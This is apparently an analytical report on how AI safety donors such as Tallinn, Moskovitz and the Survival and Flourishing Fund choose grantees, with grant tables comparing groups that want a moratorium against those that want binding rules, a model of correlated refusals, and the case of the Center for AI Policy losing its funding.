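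Much of FLI's money came from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, who has put the chance of catastrophe from AI at around 10 per cent. In 2021 he gave FLI a huge quantity of another cryptocurrency, Shiba Inu. FLI valued the gift at about $665 million, though selling that much of a token can push its price down sharply. Buterin's preferred remedy is to speed up technologies that favour defence over attack, but he has also proposed that the world should be able to cut its available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two at a critical moment. Although he would count as a moderate by his risk estimate, this proposal is closer to what moratorium campaigners want.

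The $7.08 million FLI gave in grants in 2025 is about 1 per cent of that gift's stated value. FLI funds AI safety fellowships, named after Buterin, for doctoral and postdoctoral researchers. In 2023 it also supported the Future Society and the Oxford China Policy Lab, neither of which is a moratorium campaign. FLI is alarmed about the risk but funds researchers and ordinary policy groups, which fits nested funding better than strict sorting, though it may express its alarm mostly through its own campaigning.

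### A donor who wants a ban

Michael Dickens is a much smaller donor with clearer criteria, and he publishes long accounts of how he decides where to donate. In late 2025 he wrote that he wanted his donations to raise the chance of a global ban on developing superintelligent AI until someone proves it safe.

His estimate of the risk is around 50 per cent, well below MIRI's near-certainty. He supports a ban because he thinks the alternatives are worse. He argues that nobody knows how to write safety rules that would prevent extinction. He would prefer such rules if somebody did, but for now he thinks the best outcome is not to build the technology yet. He expects milder regulation, alignment research and a ban campaign all to fail, and calls the campaign the least bad plan available. He admitted that he had no strong argument for this ranking, only an impression that the other plans are worse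 than people think and that a pause is less hopeless than they think.

He thinks milder measures might work, and that some would make a ban easier later. Monitoring large computing clusters, for example, would help a government that decided to shut them down. His view differs in degree from that of donors who favour regulation, but the difference has a large effect on which organisations he funds.

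Dickens looked for a grantmaker to defer to but found none he trusted enough, though he trusted SFF the most. He thinks a large minority of people in AI safety are predictably making things worse. He has seen groups that seemed to put extinction risk first go on to do unrelated or harmful work, so he wants organisations to signal "credibly and loudly" that their priority is AI misalignment, the danger of powerful AI pursuing goals its makers didn't intend.

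His choices follow from that. The protest group PauseAI US was his favourite charity, as it had been the year before. He ranked MIRI highly, partly because he had liked it for ten years and expected to keep liking it. Among groups that lobby politicians, he leaned towards ControlAI because it was the most open about its work and the most focused on extinction. He was wary of the AI Policy Network because it had warned on its website about an adversary reaching powerful AI before the United States. He feared this warning would encourage a race, though a moderate donor might have considered it sensible politics.

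Agreeing with him about a ban wasn't enough to get his money. He had donated to protest groups in 2024 on little more than a guess that protests work, and then reviewed the research. He found good evidence that nationwide peaceful protests have an effect, but no good evidence about small ones. The evidence on disruptive protests was mixed, so he remained sceptical of Stop AI, which uses more disruptive tactics. He turned down the Existential Risk Observatory in 2024 largely because it was based in the Netherlands, far from the governments he thought mattered most, but a year later he decided he had been too harsh.

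Tax law also limited his options, because most of his charitable money was in a donor-advised fund, which gives the donor a tax deduction immediately and pays charities later. These funds can't give to political groups, so ControlAI and PauseAI US weren't competing for the same dollars. A campaign that lobbies can therefore miss donations from people who fully agree with it.

### MIRI asks the public

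MIRI's December 2025 fundraiser, its first since 2019, is a good test of how much donors like Dickens can provide together. Between the two fundraisers, MIRI had largely given up technical research to warn the public and draft an international agreement to stop superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares had just published a bestseller, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, though MIRI said the costs far exceeded any income from the book.

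MIRI (2025) expected to spend about $7.1 million that year and end it with $10 million in reserve. It wanted $16 million in reserve, enough for two years at a projected $8 million a year, so it set a fundraising goal of $6 million, with $4.4 million to come from donors and $1.6 million from the SFF match. It warned that it didn't know how many past donors would support its new work.

About 350 donors gave just over $1.8 million, about 41% of what MIRI had hoped to get from them. The average gift was a little over $5,000, but only about 50 people gave that much or more. The 155 returning donors gave 62% of the money, and the 195 new ones gave the rest. More than two thirds of the money arrived on or after 25 December, including $582,427 on the last day of the year.

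The shortfall isn't good evidence that donors disliked MIRI's new message. Including the match, the fundraiser brought in more than any other MIRI has run, and a fall in cryptocurrency prices in the last quarter of 2025 may have led some of its traditional supporters to give less. Many old donors stayed after MIRI turned to campaigning. Nobody can tell how many of the others left because of the change and how many stopped giving for other reasons over the six years. In a good year, the public covers about a quarter of MIRI's spending.

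MIRI received two much larger gifts early in 2026. A donor who wanted to complete its $6 million goal offered $2.9 million in January, and Moskovitz gave $10 million shortly afterwards. MIRI disclosed both in June in *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026).

| Source of MIRI's money, December 2025 to early 2026 | Amount |
|---|---|
| About 350 individual donors | $1.8M |
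| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $1.6M |
| Anonymous donor | $2.9M |
| Dustin Moskovitz | $10M |
| Total | $16.3M |

MIRI counts all of SFF's money as matching funds, including the speculation grant, which makes no difference to the total.

Moskovitz supplied about three fifths of the money. His gift was larger than any single grant that Open Philanthropy had recommended for MIRI, which by 2024 apparently could no longer get that funder's money. In October 2025, about three months before the gift, he was still keeping his distance from people who want a pause, and MIRI is one of their best-known organisations.

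MIRI didn't report Moskovitz's reasons. He may have come to favour a halt. He may not favour one but think it useful for somebody to argue for it, much as Muehlhauser wanted people who expected disaster to say so loudly. Or he may have thought MIRI had done well with the book. Whatever the reason, the gift counts against strict sorting, and against the idea that he won't fund anyone who wants a moratorium. MIRI names him personally as the donor and doesn't mention Coefficient Giving or Good Ventures, so a list of Coefficient Giving's grants may be a poor guide to what Moskovitz himself is willing to fund.

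The money also changed MIRI's position with other donors. By its own account, its reserves roughly tripled, and it had enough money for the next few years. If Rose-Ackerman's argument about untied money is right, an organisation in that position may be free to ignore donors who partly agree with it.

### Wealth from the AI companies

The largest pool of possible money belongs to people who built AI companies. Ransohoff (2026), in *The third wave of American philanthropy*, estimated in May that it could add between $37 billion and $100 billion a year to the giving that donors intend, across all causes. Her lower figure came from three holdings, valued at the time:

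- The OpenAI Foundation owned 26% of OpenAI. At a valuation of $850 billion, that was about $220 billion.
- Anthropic's seven co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. If they owned 13% of a company worth $900 billion, the pledge came to about $90 billion.
- Anthropic's employees had put shares aside for charity, many of them under a generous matching scheme. She allowed about $60 billion for these.

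Together they add up to about $370 billion, and spending a tenth of that each year would come to $37 billion. The higher figure assumes both companies double in value and donors spend 15% a year.

Neither figure is a forecast of grants to AI safety. More than half of the $370 billion belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, which funds work to cure diseases, among other things, and many Anthropic employees want to help the world's poorest people or farm animals.

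The sum depends heavily on the spending rate. In Asterisk's discussion *What should we do about all this AI money?* (2026), Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, pointed out that even wealthy people have tended to give away only 1 or 1.5 per cent a year. At that rate, $370 billion would produce about $4–6 billion a year. He worried that the money would sit in donor-advised funds, which have no minimum payout. Berger was less concerned, since such funds pay out around 20 per cent a year on average. Reich added that the estimate might be too low, because people who expect AI to transform the world within ten years may see little point in saving for later.

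Anthropic has since gone public. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (November 2026) reports a valuation of $1.5 trillion and puts the founders' pledge at $112 billion. If both figures are based on the same share price, the founders own about 9% of the company, less than Ransohoff assumed, but the rise in the company's value more than made up for the difference. Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares into a new public benefit fund, which would be worth about $75 billion at that valuation and which her total didn't include.

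Very little of this had reached anyone by the spring. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions* (March 2026) found some political donations. (Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, which stands to advise some of these donors.)

| Item | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledge at a $380B valuation, March 2026 | $37.8B | Pledge, estimated by Transformer |
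| Founders' pledge at a $900B valuation, May 2026 | about $90B | Pledge, estimated by Ransohoff |
| Founders' pledge at the listing price, November 2026 | $112B | Pledge, reported by KSL |
| Anthropic to Public First Action, which backs candidates who support AI safety rules | $20M | Given by the company |
| Anthropic employees to four candidates' campaigns | $401,250 | Given by individuals |

The pledge's value on paper tripled in eight months, although the founders' promise stayed the same, and it could shrink as quickly. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* (2026) points out that if AI shares fell sharply, the money for independent checks on AI companies would fall at the same time.

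#### What the new donors think about risk

Five per cent of Ransohoff's lower figure would match the roughly $1.85 billion that AI safety donors are giving in 2026. The views of whoever directed that 5 per cent would then matter about as much as those of all the present donors together.

In the model with a $100 million moderate donor and a $30 million alarmed one, the 10% grantee received $83 million and the 90% grantee $20 million. If a new donor with another $100 million agrees with the moderate donor, the 10% grantee's income doubles to about $167 million and the 90% grantee's stays at $20 million. If the new donor agrees with the alarmed donor instead, the 90% grantee's income rises to about $87 million, more than the 10% grantee's $83 million.

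Most of the newcomers will probably resemble the moderate donor, at least in the remedies they favor. People who think building advanced AI is reckless are unlikely to take a job building it. Transformer wrote that MIRI and PauseAI would probably get little money from Anthropic shares, and that groups doing alignment research or testing models would probably get more. Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, has argued for measures that reduce risk without slowing the companies down.

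The same disagreement appears in the comments on a LessWrong post, *Anthropic's ownership is like 10% founder* (2026). One commenter expected nearly all Anthropic donations to go to inoffensive safety research that companies already do. Another replied that Anthropic's leaders seem to want slower progress, since the company has written that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause AI development, and that it expects it would do so if its rivals verifiably did the same. The first commenter answered that the company doesn't behave as though it wants to slow down, and thought that its leaders are in any case more optimistic about solving alignment without a pause and would spend their money accordingly. That seems the stronger argument, because a person can welcome a coordinated pause and still see no reason to pay people to campaign for one.

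But the clearest examples of how Anthropic's early backers give their money suggest the opposite. Tallinn led its first major investment round and Moskovitz took part, yet together they supplied $11.6 million of MIRI's $16.3 million. Neither works at the company, and both were funding AI safety before Anthropic existed, so its employees may well behave differently.

The post gives quick guesses, with a warning not to defer to them, about how much of Anthropic's value would reach good AI safety work. The founders would spend 17% of their stake on such work and the staff 14% of theirs. Investors who are themselves AI safety donors own about 5% of the investors' shares and would spend 70% of that on such work. Weighted by ownership, this comes to about 7% of the company, or roughly $105 billion at the listing price. Another guess in the post is that funding AI safety nonprofits until superintelligence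 arrives would cost only about $7 billion in today's money. If both guesses were roughly right, there would be enough money to fund every existing group many times over, and a moratorium group would lack money only because nobody who had it wanted to fund the group.

The donors' advisers matter too. Berger said in the Asterisk discussion that he expected new donors to defer to organisations like his well under half the time, partly because the OpenAI Foundation won't defer to them at all. He told Smith that Coefficient Giving has "basically no idea" how much money it will handle, because Anthropic's donors are a collection of individuals. A few of those donors might well be alarmed if they chose separately, but if most followed one adviser, an alarmed grantee would have to convince that adviser.

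METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, told Transformer that it doesn't accept donations from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major risk decisions. It has turned down money to protect its impartiality. MIRI, the Center for AI Safety and FAR AI had no published policy on gifts from AI company staff when Transformer reported in March.

Small donors have already begun to plan around the windfall. Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting new pathogens, argued in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (December 2025) that donations from people like him would probably do much more good in the next few months than in a few years, and that he should probably give more right away. He regretted not giving more to the careers charity 80,000 Hours before Open Philanthropy began funding it. He acknowledged that Anthropic's employees might want to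 fund different things from him. For a supporter of moratorium groups, that possibility matters most, and it weakens the case for hurrying, since a group that Anthropic's staff won't fund will need small donors just as much in 2028.

Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027, according to KSL. Grant records for 2025 and 2026 therefore show mainly what the older donors chose.

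## Who funds whom: the grant records side by side

If these older donors are divided by how alarmed they are, the records of their grants to well-known grantees since January 2024 should show it.

Twelve grantees make a reasonable sample. Ten have appeared already: MIRI, ControlAI, AI Futures Project, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), FAR AI, METR, GovAI, Redwood Research, RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center and Epoch AI. The other two are Palisade Research, which stages experiments in which AI models misbehave, and Forethought, which studies how society could cope with the arrival of very capable AI.

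### What each pattern predicts

Tallinn can represent the alarmed donors, since the restrictions he wants go as far as global off-switches. Moskovitz can represent the moderate ones, at least on remedies, since he was still keeping his distance from calls for a pause in October 2025. If strict sorting holds, the two men should share few grantees. If funding is nested, Tallinn should fund nearly every group, while Moskovitz should leave out those that want a moratorium. If there is a uniform penalty, the groups that want a moratorium should get little from either man.

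Whether two donors share few grantees depends on how many they would share by chance. Suppose Tallinn funds 10 of the 12 organisations and Moskovitz funds six. If Moskovitz picked his six at random, he would share five of them with Tallinn on average (6 × 10/12). If their different views led them to fund different organisations, they would share fewer than five.

Donors can also have few grantees in common for reasons unrelated to how alarmed they are. In late 2024 Tallinn, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) and a third donor, Blake Borgeson, paid for nine projects to build controls into AI chips, so that countries could check each other's compliance with an agreement about AI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) lists each donor's grants. FLI gave $1 million to five of the projects and Tallinn gave $2.7 million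 to the other four. FLI and Tallinn are among the most alarmed donors in the field and were advised by the same four recommenders, but they had no grantee in common. They had probably divided the grants by type of recipient, since all of FLI's money went to universities and nonprofits and all of Tallinn's went to companies.

### Which records are complete enough

The overlap can be calculated properly only for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which lists its recommendations by grantee. Since 2026 it has listed Moskovitz's share of each recommendation beside Tallinn's.

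The other donors' records have larger gaps. Coefficient Giving's public database omits some of its biggest grants. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) stopped publishing payout reports after the first quarter of 2024, almost exactly when this comparison begins, and its earlier reports were also incomplete. One of them, *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), covers 327 grants over 16 months, but 52 of the grantees, who had received $1.41 million in total, asked the fund not to publish a report on their grants. But the LTFF's small grants mattered less to these twelve.

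SFF's list can also mislead because it sometimes names a charity that only passes the money on. For 2026 it names MIRI as the receiving charity for $851,000 meant for AI Impacts and the Eisenstat Research Program. Counting that as MIRI's own income would overstate Moskovitz's and Tallinn's support for a moratorium. Similarly, the $580,000 that SFF recommended for the Safe AI Forum in 2024 went through FAR AI. The table below leaves out such money.

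Tallinn gave some of his 2024 money outside the S-process. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Initiative Committee* page describes two to five anonymous voters who meet with Tallinn and two advisers and approach organisations themselves, so Tallinn could fund an organisation he favoured even if it had never applied to SFF. In 2024 the committee gave Epoch AI $600,000, and CAIS and its lobbying arm, the CAIS Action Fund, $2.3 million.

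### Classing the twelve

Few of the twelve organisations publish a risk estimate, so the fairest way to classify them is by what they publicly ask governments to do.

MIRI and ControlAI support a moratorium. By the time of its December 2025 fundraiser, MIRI was drafting an international agreement to stop superintelligence. ControlAI published a plan in October 2024 to keep anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years.

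CAIS supports binding rules. In May 2023 it organised a one-sentence statement, signed by many leading researchers, saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority". The statement is as strongly worded as anything MIRI has published, but it included no remedy. In 2024 the Action Fund backed a specific one by co-sponsoring SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest AI models, but the governor vetoed it.

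The other nine mainly do research, testing or forecasting, and campaigning for either remedy isn't their purpose, though their employees may well have strong views. Guessing an organisation's view from the people it hosts is risky. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), a page on FAR AI's website, reports that prominent scientists including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio called for emergency preparations at a meeting in Venice hosted by FAR AI's Safe AI Forum. FAR AI could have hosted them without agreeing. GovAI also has practical reasons to stay out of campaigns. Its annual report for 2024 says that people from its training programmes had gone on to jobs in government, AI companies and civil society, and some of those employers might become warier of GovAI if it publicly demanded a ban.

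Two of the nine organisations are hard to classify. Palisade's experiments and the AI Futures Project's scenarios are meant to alarm people, so a reader could reasonably put both closer to MIRI than to Epoch AI. Repeating the comparison with both reclassified would show whether the results change.

### The table

Amounts are in thousands of dollars. Tallinn's columns include his Initiative Committee grants and matching pledges, some of which grantees may not have collected in full. The Moskovitz column covers SFF's 2026 main round and his direct gift to MIRI early that year. The last column lists only examples, so a blank there doesn't mean Coefficient Giving, FLI or the LTFF gave nothing.

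| Organisation | Class | Tallinn 2024 | Tallinn 2025 | Tallinn 2026 | Moskovitz 2026 | Examples of other grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Moratorium | 54 | 1,607 | 0 | 10,000 | |
| ControlAI | Moratorium | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| CAIS and its Action Fund | Binding rules | 5,067 | 1,061 | 492 | 0 | FLI, $21,000 in 2024 |
| Palisade Research | Research | 586 | 1,133 | 482 | 1,360 | |
| AI Futures Project | Research | 505 | 2,035 | 1,305 | 0 | |
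| FAR AI | Research | 383 | 919 | 104 | 771 | |
| METR | Research | 204 | 548 | 2,201 | 0 | |
| GovAI | Research | 0 | 756 | 826 | 0 | |
| RAND's centre | Research | 0 | 1,022 | 0 | 0 | Coefficient Giving, amount not stated |
| Epoch AI | Research | 600 | 0 | 104 | 542 | Coefficient Giving, $68M over three years |
| Forethought | Research | 0 | 103 | 0 | 0 | |
| Redwood Research | Research | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Coefficient Giving, $36M in 2025 and over $70M since |

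The 2024 figures come mostly from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), and the rest from the fund's later lists.

Tallinn gave the twelve about $22.1 million, of which 62% went to the research groups, 30% to CAIS and its Action Fund, and 8% to MIRI. Although he is alarmed about AI himself, this split suggests that he did not choose grantees mainly for how alarmed they were.

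MIRI's row also shows how much luck and timing affect any single year's grants. Its award rose thirtyfold between 2024 and 2025, although MIRI wanted a halt in both years. The 2025 round was much larger and had new recommenders, two of them from MIRI. From the 2024 record alone, a reader might have concluded that even Tallinn's recommenders penalised MIRI for its views.

### Counting the overlap

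| Class | Organisations | Funded by Tallinn | Funded by Moskovitz | Funded by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium | 2 | 1 (50%) | 1 (50%) | 1 (50%) |
| Binding rules | 1 | 1 (100%) | 0 | 0 |
| Research | 9 | 8 (89%) | 3 (33%) | 3 (33%) |
| All | 12 | 10 (83%) | 4 (33%) | 4 (33%) |

Moskovitz's count is too low because most of Coefficient Giving's money is also his. Adding its known grants to Redwood and RAND raises his total to at least six of the twelve grantees, five of which Tallinn also funded. Tallinn has funded ten of the twelve, so we would expect an overlap of five if the choices were random. These twelve therefore give no sign that the two donors avoid each other's grantees. Further searching would probably find Coefficient Giving grants to some of the other six, and most of those would add to the overlap.

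Counting Palisade and the AI Futures Project as moratorium groups barely changes Tallinn's pattern. He then funds three of the four moratorium groups (75%) and six of the seven remaining research groups (86%). Moskovitz's direct giving would cover two of the four moratorium groups (50%) and two of the seven research groups (29%). If funding were nested, a moderate donor would instead fund a larger share of the research groups than of the moratorium groups.

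The nested pattern fits Tallinn's grants better. He funded organisations in every class, and the two he did not fund, Redwood and ControlAI, are at opposite ends of the range. Redwood had little need of his money. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that it runs on its Coefficient Giving grant. SFF had funded Redwood in earlier years, so it presumably had no objection to Redwood's views. ControlAI is more puzzling because its aims are close to MIRI's. It may never have applied, it may have had enough money from elsewhere, or the recommenders may have disliked something other than its position.

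Through the end of 2025, the grant record fits nested funding fairly well. Tallinn funded both MIRI and research groups, while Open Philanthropy, by Habryka's account, had stopped funding MIRI by 2024. The record looks quite different from 2026, because Moskovitz's $10 million gift made him a much larger donor to MIRI than Tallinn, whose awards to it since 2024 total $1.66 million. A single gift shouldn't settle the matter, but it is hard to call Moskovitz unwilling to fund a group that advocates a moratorium when he has become its biggest recent supporter.

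Research still receives the larger grants. Coefficient Giving has committed at least $138 million to Redwood and Epoch AI, more than 13 times Moskovitz's gift to MIRI. This is partly because experiments on AI models need engineers and computing power, which cost far more than writing and lobbying. MIRI might also have struggled to use another $100 million well, because its next few years were already funded.

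Twelve organisations are too few to make the percentages reliable. If SFF had given ControlAI $10,000, Tallinn's share of the moratorium class would have doubled. All twelve are also well known, and an alarmed group that every donor turned down early would probably never have become well known enough to be included. The sample therefore can't rule out a penalty that keeps new moratorium groups from getting started.

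### One round, two donors

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 main round is a larger sample, with 115 recommendations. Tallinn contributed to all of them, and Moskovitz contributed to 70.

Moskovitz appears to have funded a subset of the other donor's grantees, but the ones he left out don't look like the most alarmed. They include METR, GovAI, CAIS, the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, all among the more conventional groups on the list. He did give Palisade $1.36 million, his fourth-largest grant in the round. His largest, $3.01 million, went to Lightcone Infrastructure, most of whose work Open Philanthropy had stopped funding. He also gave $785,000 to the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-of-centre think tank of a kind Good Ventures had been reluctant to support.

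Moskovitz most likely uses SFF for projects that his main advisers don't cover, and leaves established groups to Coefficient Giving. He very probably doesn't prefer protesters to METR, though SFF's list alone would give that impression.

He also gave $480,000 to PauseAI Global, a protest organisation that calls for a pause in AI development, and Tallinn gave it $1,017,000. Their combined $1,497,000 is about 75 times the $20,000 that Lightspeed Grants recommended for PauseAI in 2023. Of the two, only Tallinn funded PauseAI's German branch, with $38,000.

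The PauseAI grant may not reflect Moskovitz's own view of the group, because he may have trusted a recommender who happened to like it. But any SFF funder can refuse to pay for a grant, so he evidently didn't object strongly enough to refuse.

The applicant pool also made overlap more likely. According to Shapira, the Survival and Flourishing Fund named Tallinn as the only Funder when the 2026 rounds opened, and applications closed on 22 April. Applicants were therefore writing for Tallinn, and nearly all of those who reached the recommenders had a speculation grant. Helpers of Tallinn, who is alarmed about AI risk, had already narrowed the list Moskovitz was choosing from, so it means little that Tallinn also funded everyone he funded.

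Some of Tallinn's contributions were also very small. He gave Modeling Cooperation $2,000, while Moskovitz gave it $106,000. He gave $9,000 to Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and Moskovitz gave $306,000. Since donors in a shared round split each grant, how much each donor gave is more informative than which donors are listed. Including matching pledges, Moskovitz paid the larger share of 46 of the 70 shared grants. Tallinn paid 68% of the grant to PauseAI, one of the other 24.

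### Campaigners compared with campaigners

The two classes in the main table differ in their work as well as their views, since MIRI and ControlAI mostly do advocacy and the nine other groups mostly do research. A donor who thinks campaigning is a poor use of money would fund the research groups more often, even with no opinion about a moratorium. Coefficient Giving, whose staff prefer building knowledge to advocacy, may be such a donor.

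Comparing advocacy groups with each other removes much of that problem. The following table covers the four groups in SFF's lists or in the twelve that want a halt, and six that seek stronger laws or enforcement. The six are the CAIS Action Fund; the AI Policy Institute, which polls Americans about AI and argues for regulation; Encode, a youth-led group that co-sponsored SB 1047; the Center for AI Policy, a lobbying group in Washington; Good Ancestors Policy, which works on Australian policy; and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), which does legal advocacy. Amounts are in thousands of dollars and combine Tallinn's money with Moskovitz's contributions to the 2026 round.

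| Advocacy group | Wants | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Halt | 54 | 1,607 | 0 |
| PauseAI Global | Halt | 0 | 0 | 1,497 |
| PauseAI Deutschland | Halt | 0 | 0 | 38 |
| ControlAI | Halt | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CAIS Action Fund | Rules | 2,621 | 772 | 0 |
| AI Policy Institute | Rules | 442 | 1,635 | 0 |
| LASST | Rules | 278 | 150 | 1,012 |
| Encode | Rules | 50 | 516 | 0 |
| Good Ancestors Policy | Rules | 171 | 0 | 532 |
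| Center for AI Policy | Rules | 288 | 0 | 0 |
| **All four wanting a halt** | | **54** | **1,607** | **1,535** |
| **All six wanting rules** | | **3,850** | **3,073** | **1,544** |

In 2024, groups that wanted rules got about 70 times as much as groups that wanted a halt. In 2025 they got about twice as much as the halt groups, and in 2026 the two got almost the same amount. These totals leave out Moskovitz's $10 million for MIRI, which went outside SFF. Including it would put the halt groups far ahead in 2026.

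The change is large enough that SFF, at least, seems unlikely to apply a fixed penalty to groups that want a moratorium. But it depends on a handful of grants. Without PauseAI Global, the halt side would have received $38,000 in 2026, and without the Initiative Committee's $1 million gift to the Action Fund, the rules side would have received much less in 2024. Deciding which groups count as advocates also takes judgement. Including several think tanks that SFF funds would raise the rules side's total, though they do more research than campaigning.

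It is also unclear why the Action Fund, the AI Policy Institute and Encode received nothing in the 2026 round. They may not have applied. SFF publishes only its awards, so its records don't show who did, but Zvi Mowshowitz's 2025 guide to nonprofits recommends several organisations that hadn't applied to either of the two preceding rounds. The limits on advocacy that Zach complained about may also have played a part. If those limits kept out groups that lobby legislators but let in a protest movement, the round favoured one type of campaign, whatever the recommenders thought of a halt.

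The two donors' own shares of the 2026 advocacy money differ in a way that the totals hide:

| 2026 round, thousands of dollars | Groups wanting a halt | Groups wanting rules | Share to a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tallinn | 1,055 | 470 | 69% |
| Moskovitz | 480 | 1,074 | 31% |

Tallinn and Moskovitz both funded groups that wanted a halt and groups that wanted rules, so a count of shared grantees would show no difference between them. But Tallinn gave more than two thirds of his advocacy money to the groups that wanted a halt, and Moskovitz gave more than two thirds of his to the groups that wanted rules. Moskovitz seems to have treated PauseAI Global, Good Ancestors Policy and LASST much alike, giving each close to $500,000. Most of the difference comes from Tallinn, who gave PauseAI $1,017,000 and Good Ancestors Policy $11,000.

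## Grantees that no donor takes

Published grant lists show almost nothing about organisations that every donor refuses. Those organisations are still a good test of whether an unusual applicant in a field with a dozen donors has a dozen separate chances of being funded.

### When four donors amount to one

Suppose four donors each accept a quarter of applicants. If they judge independently, an applicant has a 32% chance of being refused by all four (0.75⁴) and a 68% chance of getting at least one grant. If they always reach the same verdict, the chance of at least one grant is 25%, the same as with a single donor. Each donor accepts a quarter of applicants in both cases, so an applicant can't tell from one donor's figures which case applies.

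| Donors, each accepting 25% | Chance of a grant if all judge independently | If they share a verdict on half of applicants | If all judge alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 44% | 34% | 25% |
| 4 | 68% | 47% | 25% |
| 8 | 90% | 57% | 25% |

When donors agree, they make the same number of grants to fewer applicants. Four donors who each fund 25 of the same 100 applicants make 100 grants in total. If they all agree, 25 applicants get four grants each and 75 get nothing. If they judge independently, about 68 applicants share the 100 grants and about 32 get nothing.

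Donors may also agree because they can all see which applicants are good. Suppose half the applicants are strong and half are weak, and each donor accepts 45% of the strong ones and 5% of the weak ones, which is still a quarter overall. A strong applicant has a 91% chance of at least one grant, and a weak one has a 19% chance. This kind of agreement does little harm, because most of the applicants who get no grant are weak.

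If three of the donors copy the first, a strong applicant's chance of funding falls to 45%. Copying also makes the refusals weaker evidence against an applicant. The chance that an applicant is strong is only about 10% after four independent refusals, but about 37% after one refusal that three others copied. An outsider who doesn't know that three of the refusals are copies will judge the applicant much too harshly.

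### The Center for AI Policy

When the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) launched in 2023, it openly told policymakers that the risk of human extinction was the reason for its proposals. Its founders thought governments would probably have to prevent unsafe AI development for several years. They lobbied the US Congress, initially with money from Lightspeed Grants and private donors.

CAIP proposed milder measures than its view of the danger implied. Its model bill would have required outside audits of the most advanced AI systems and let a small government office block a release if the audit was inadequate. The bill also covered liability, reporting on sales of AI chips, and emergency powers, though it didn't include a pause. Jason Green-Lowe, the executive director, thought a global moratorium would probably protect people better if governments could enact and enforce one. But when the idea came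 up, congressional staff stared blankly and soon ended the meeting. He argued that the bill would at least give the government the data and experts it would need to order a pause later.

In the model of donors and grantees, CAIP's position resembles that of the 40% grantee, which both donors liked somewhat and neither liked best.

Donors gave to CAIP readily at first. Green-Lowe recalled that in 2024 several wrote six-figure cheques after a half-hour video call. He spent about 80 hours hiring someone but only about an hour raising the money for a year of that person's salary. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's $288,000 for CAIP that year included $185,000 from the Main Track and $64,000 from the Freedom Track, so its support came from more than one group of recommenders.

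In 2025 the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) lost more than half its funding. In May, Green-Lowe appealed to the public for money, when CAIP had about $150,000 in the bank and was spending $133,000 a month. He listed eight donors and advisers he had approached without success: Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic, the LTFF, Manifund, MIRI, the blogger Scott Alexander and JueYan Zhang. Their views of the risk varied widely, and MIRI was among the most alarmed organisations in the field. CAIP laid off most of its staff in June. It estimates that it would need about $150,000 a month for at least six months, or $900,000, to restart.

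If eight independent donors each accepted a quarter of applicants, all eight would refuse a given applicant 10% of the time. But of the eight donors in CAIP's case, at most six considered it in 2025. Manifund's staff replied to the appeal that they hadn't spoken with CAIP before, and offered to pass on the money if CAIP raised at least $50,000 through their site. The LTFF had sent a form rejection in March 2024, when, by Green-Lowe's account, CAIP's reputation was still good. A year later he wrote to the fund's head, but the email went to a spam folder.

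#### What the donors told CAIP

Open Philanthropy gave the most specific reasons for not funding CAIP. Its staff praised the group's policy ideas but doubted its political skill and found its lobbying record too weak. They also held lobbying groups to an especially high standard, partly because gifts to them get worse tax treatment and money for them is scarce. Longview's staff wrote that they saw more promising opportunities in AI policy than their donors could fund. Macroscopic gave no reason.

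None of these donors cited CAIP's view of the risk as a reason for refusing. One LTFF manager worried instead that CAIP was blurring its message about extinction to win political influence. Green-Lowe cited three recent articles in which CAIP had stated its fear of extinction plainly, but the manager didn't respond to them directly.

Green-Lowe concluded that CAIP's reputation had quietly collapsed and that nobody would tell him why. He blamed the way AI safety donors make decisions. He had once helped run grant rounds for homelessness services, where judges scored applications against published criteria. A rehousing programme could earn up to 8 points for providing as many flats as it had promised, and everyone could see the scores. AI safety donors mostly work without such criteria, which makes it hard to notice a mistake that several of them share. One grantmaker objected that fixed targets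 invite abuse, because a lobbying group could hold worthless meetings to meet them. Green-Lowe replied that donors could score the quality of the meetings too, and overrule the total if they explain why.

#### The case for trusting the refusals

A commenter on the appeal drew the opposite conclusion, taking large donors' silence about CAIP as a bad sign. The commenter argued that large donors usually know more than outsiders and have little reason to criticise a struggling group in public. If they had thought CAIP was good but too political for them, they would probably have recommended it to less constrained donors, or said publicly that they had no important objection, as an Open Philanthropy employee had done for Lightcone.

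Some later evidence supports this reading. A former employee wrote after the closure that CAIP had hired too quickly, put people in jobs that didn't suit them and lacked a clear direction. People familiar with the donors had told this employee that CAIP's own failings mattered more than any general dislike of advocacy. One LTFF manager, who had worked at CAIP until February 2024, was unimpressed by its results.

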